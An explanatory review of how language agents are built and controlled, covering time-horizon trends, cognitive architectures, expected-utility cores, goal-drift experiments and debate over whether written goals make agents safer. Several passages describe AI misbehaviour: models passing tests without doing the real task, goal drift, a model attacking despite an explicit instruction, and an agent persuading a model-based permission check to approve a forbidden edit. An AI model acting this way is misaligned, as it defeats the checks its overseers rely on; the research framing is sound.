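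METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the agent completes half the time. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 estimate by Kwa and colleagues that the time horizon had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

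The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizon were 10 hours, the true one could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

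Longer tasks are still harder for agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own and 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks. In March, they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a research task has no test to run at the end, an agent that has misunderstood the goal may not find out.

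### The comparison with older architectures

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), known as CoALA, proposed describing these agents in terms from older models of the mind. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), CoALA divides an agent into memory, actions and a decision process that plans, executes and observes. Some actions are internal, such as reasoning or looking something up in memory, and others affect the outside world. Memory has a short-term part and three long-term parts, which store events, facts and skills. In the password task, the long-term parts could hold a record of yesterday's failed fix, a note on how the website builds its links, and a script for running the tests.

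CoALA draws on Soar and ACT-R, two architectures built to model human thinking. When Soar can't decide what to do, it sets a subgoal, then stores the solution as a new rule. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) notes that CoALA also divides problems into smaller ones but doesn't prescribe a mechanism for turning solutions into rules. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA names different kinds of memory without giving them different rules. A fact should last until better evidence replaces it, whereas one user's complaint should fade from memory unless it turns out to matter.

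Fan and Lan make a broader version of this objection. Two agents may both have a "planner", but in one the plan might determine the next action, while in the other it is only a note that the model can ignore. They therefore compared mechanisms instead of labels across ten older architectures, the eight software families and 42 more specialised systems. They used a five-level scale to rate how far each mechanism had been carried over. The last column below applies this scale to commitment in the password task.

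| Level | What the new system needs | What this could look like |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | The manual calls the agent "committed" |
| D1 | An operation with a similar role | The program has a command for setting a goal |
| D2 | Explicit stored information | The program records the goal, its status and the reason for it |
| D3 | A trigger that changes what the system does | Three failed fixes make the agent reconsider its approach |
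| D4 | Experience that changes the control rule | The agent learns from earlier jobs how many failures should trigger this |

For six of the ten older architectures, Fan and Lan found at least one modern system that had reached D4 on some mechanism. For BDI and two others, the highest level was D3. For Hearsay-II, in which specialised programs add to a shared partial solution, it was D2. So designers have rebuilt many of the older mechanisms, often without borrowing them directly.

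Commitment to goals is one of the remaining gaps in language agents. Some systems combine a language model with an explicit BDI loop, and others revise a plan when it fails. But Fan and Lan found none with a general way to continue, reconsider, delegate, suspend and abandon goals that also lets the agent change its method without silently changing the goal. An agent that had this could, in the password task, give up on encoding the address and try another fix, while a separate record kept the constraint "without changing the database" in force. The rescue boat that Rizzo and colleagues programmed can already postpone, replan and drop goals, but it has no language model to propose new ones.

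This finding rests on one person's coding of the systems, which no second coder has checked. The levels describe the best example the review found by July 2026, not how common such mechanisms are. The review also excluded product descriptions that couldn't be tied to a specific version, so an AI company could have solved the problem in an agent it hasn't documented. A higher level also doesn't mean better performance. An agent that fixes one bug in ten minutes may not need a formal record of its intentions.

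### Adding an expected-utility calculation

Other researchers have tried to improve language agents from the opposite direction, by making them calculate.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, took the final decision away from the model. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the outcome, such as the weather.
2. It describes how likely each possibility is, in phrases such as "somewhat likely", which the program turns into probabilities.
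3. It ranks combinations of an action and a scenario, and the program fits utilities to these rankings.
4. The program calculates each action's expected utility and returns the highest.

This design is a decision-theory core with a language model supplying the numbers. Liu, Fu and colleagues tested it by having it choose which fruit a farmer should plant and which stock an investor should buy.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) leaves the decision to the model but gives it explicit probabilities. In the paper's simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can guess immediately or check a box first, but checking multiplies the prize's value by γ. The best policy is to guess the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check it.

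Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 0.5, guessing at once is worth 0.6 and checking first is worth 0.45, so the model should guess. If γ is 0.8, it should check the first box. It finds the prize there with probability 0.6 and gets 0.8. Otherwise it should check a second box, which reveals where the prize is, and it gets 0.64. The expected value of checking is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.736, which is more than the 0.6 from guessing at once.

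Ding and colleagues also used two more realistic tasks. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or accept a penalty to look it up. In the other, it had to read a data file in an unknown format and could accept a penalty to test its assumptions before running its code.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, put the calculation into the loop itself. Before every step, their program scores five moves (respond, retrieve, call a tool, verify and stop) and makes the one with the highest score:

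U = gain − λ₁ × step cost − λ₂ × uncertainty − λ₃ × redundancy

The λs are weights that the operator can adjust. Suppose they are all 0.5. Another search has an estimated gain of 0.6, a cost of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.3 and, because it resembles an earlier search, a redundancy of 0.5, so it scores 0.1. Responding has an estimated gain of 0.5, the same cost and uncertainty, and no redundancy. It scores 0.25, so the agent responds.

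The table gives the main results. F1 measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1.

| Task | Measure | Comparison | Result without the addition | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit to plant | Best choice | OpenAI's o1-preview | 33.3% | 73.3% |
| Share to buy | Best choice | OpenAI's o1-preview | 35.0% | 64.2% |
| Boxes | Followed the best policy | Same model without probabilities | 23% | 94% |
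| Factual questions | Reward after costs | Same model without probabilities | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Data files | Reward after costs | Same model without probabilities, both trained on the task | 0.259 | 0.268 |
| Questions that need several facts | F1 | Same model deciding freely what to do next | 0.266 | 0.236 |

The first two results are less impressive than they look. The 120 fruit problems are all the possible menus of two or more fruits from the same seven, in the same year, so a single correct ranking of the seven fruits would solve every problem. The share problems also use only seven shares and a single month. The probabilities may not have helped much, since accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3% when Liu, Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities in a smaller version of the fruit test. Most of the benefit seems to have come from making the model compare specific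 scenarios.

In the boxes task, the researchers gave the model exact probabilities, which a real agent rarely has. The model also needed to reason before acting. With its reasoning switched off, it followed the best policy only 20% of the time, even with the probabilities. In the other two tasks, the probabilities were estimates, and the gains were small.

The data-file task also shows how training on expected reward can fail to produce an agent that maximises it. A model trained without explicit probabilities learned to run at least one test before its first attempt at the code, whether or not testing was worth the penalty. The model that received probabilities during training adjusted its testing to the size of the penalty.

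The utility-guided program did worse than the model deciding freely, and used 1,294 tokens (pieces of text) per question compared with 547. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report a saving of up to 10.6%, but only relative to the basic version of their own program. The likely weakness is that the program relies on the model's estimates of its own gain and uncertainty, which had correlations of 0.15 and 0.01 with the quality of the final answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues present the program mainly as a way to inspect and adjust an agent, and it does allow this because an operator can see which term made the agent continue.

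None of these calculations replaced the written goal. The utility-guided program chooses between searching and answering, but the model still interprets the question and decides what to search for. Such a core also has no general incentive to acquire resources, because its five moves give it no way to compare the worlds that would result.

### Goal drift

An agent that works for many hours may gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given, a problem called *goal drift*. In the password task, it might fix the link, tidy the surrounding code, update a library it uses, and end up rewriting the login system. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch because each step looks reasonable after the one before. A plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, and a check at the end may find the problem only after the agent has wasted a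 lot of work. The paper proposes training a second agent to watch the first and intervene.

Menon and colleagues measured drift in a simulated hedge fund. The agent had written instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to invest in companies with low emissions. If the agent has invested all its money, its drift score is the share in low-emission companies rather than profitable ones, so a 30% share gives a score of 0.3.

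GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted under this pressure. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps and had each newer model take over with its history and the same written goal as before. Two models that had resisted the pressure, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

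In a harder version, the instructions told the agent to minimise emissions first and switch to profit once it passed a threshold. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase for 32 steps, and then newer models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable companies but didn't sell the old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, but it could equally be poor execution of the right goal.

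These results matter for long tasks because agents often inherit work from a cheaper model or from their own earlier sessions. An agent that resists pressure when it starts with a clean record may do worse when it inherits a messy one. The evidence is limited. Each result comes from ten runs, the main takeover test used a single history from GPT-4o-mini, and all the models are at least a year old. In a second simulation, of prioritising hospital patients, the effect of an inherited history depended strongly on the setting.

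### Whether written goals are safer

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that this way of building agents makes them easier to keep safe. Their argument addresses three problems:

- *Choosing a reward.* Designers don't have to turn "help customers reset their passwords" into a number. They can give the agent the sentence, and the model already knows a great deal about what people mean by it.
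- *Learning the wrong goal.* The CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was always there. A language agent gets its goal when it starts work, so someone can simply tell it to find the coin.
- *Reading the system.* The agent stores its goals, plans and beliefs as text. An engineer can read them, predict what it will do roughly as one would predict a person's behaviour, and correct a mistake by editing a sentence.

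The main objection is that the written goal affects the agent's behaviour only through the trained model. The model interprets the goal and chooses each step, and developers trained it with rewards. If that training taught it to pursue passing tests, for instance, it may respond to "fix the password reset" with code that passes the tests but doesn't help any customers. The first two problems would then reappear in the training, and the third would reappear because the stored text would describe a goal that the model wasn't pursuing. Loosemore and his critics disagreed about the same issue, whether a system that understands what people want will also pursue it.

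The objection shows that writing down a goal doesn't guarantee the agent will pursue it, but it doesn't show that a typical model has a rival goal. Part of the argument for written goals was also that they are easier to correct. A designer who builds an expected-utility core has to get the utility function right in advance, whereas an engineer who notices that a language agent has misunderstood its goal can add another sentence. This helps only if the agent responds to that sentence. Menon and colleagues note that an agent that never drifts from its goal could be harder to correct, and that its persistence would remove one of the present limits on long-term deception.

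### Where control lies

In a language agent, the control program limits what the agent can do and for how long, and the written goal usually determines what it pursues within those limits. The trained model determines how the agent interprets that goal and how much weight the goal carries. The evidence for some of these claims is stronger than for others.

Menon and colleagues ran something very close to the test for a controlling part on the written goal. They let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions, keeping the model and the history the same. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The written goal therefore controlled the models that switched, while the record of what the agent had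 been doing mattered more in the other two, though nobody had told these models that their instructions had changed.

An agent may also have more than one written goal. In another test, the original instructions asked for profit and a later message from the user asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the original instructions in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning nearly always followed the user. Editing the original instructions would therefore control some agents but not others. Wording also matters, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully from an inherited history only when its instructions made clear that existing investments counted too.

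These comparisons are also the best evidence here that the trained model influences an agent's behaviour, because different models behaved differently with the same instructions and history. But replacing a model changes its skill, its reading of the instructions and any goals it has learned, and the results don't show which of these changes made the difference. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test is more worrying, because the model sometimes attacked despite an explicit instruction not to.

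The program's control is the easiest to establish. If the agent can reach the database only through a check that rejects every edit, it can't edit the database, whatever the model outputs. The program can also determine how much work the agent does. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues removed either the gain estimate or the stopping control from their scoring program, average use rose from 1,294 tokens per question to over 2,700, even though the model was the same.

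But this control is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. Fan and Lan point out that current systems often use another model call to decide which actions to allow. If the permission check in the password task uses a second model to judge whether a database edit looks reasonable, a persuasive explanation from the first model may get the edit approved. Whether the engineer's limit holds then depends on how developers trained the second model.
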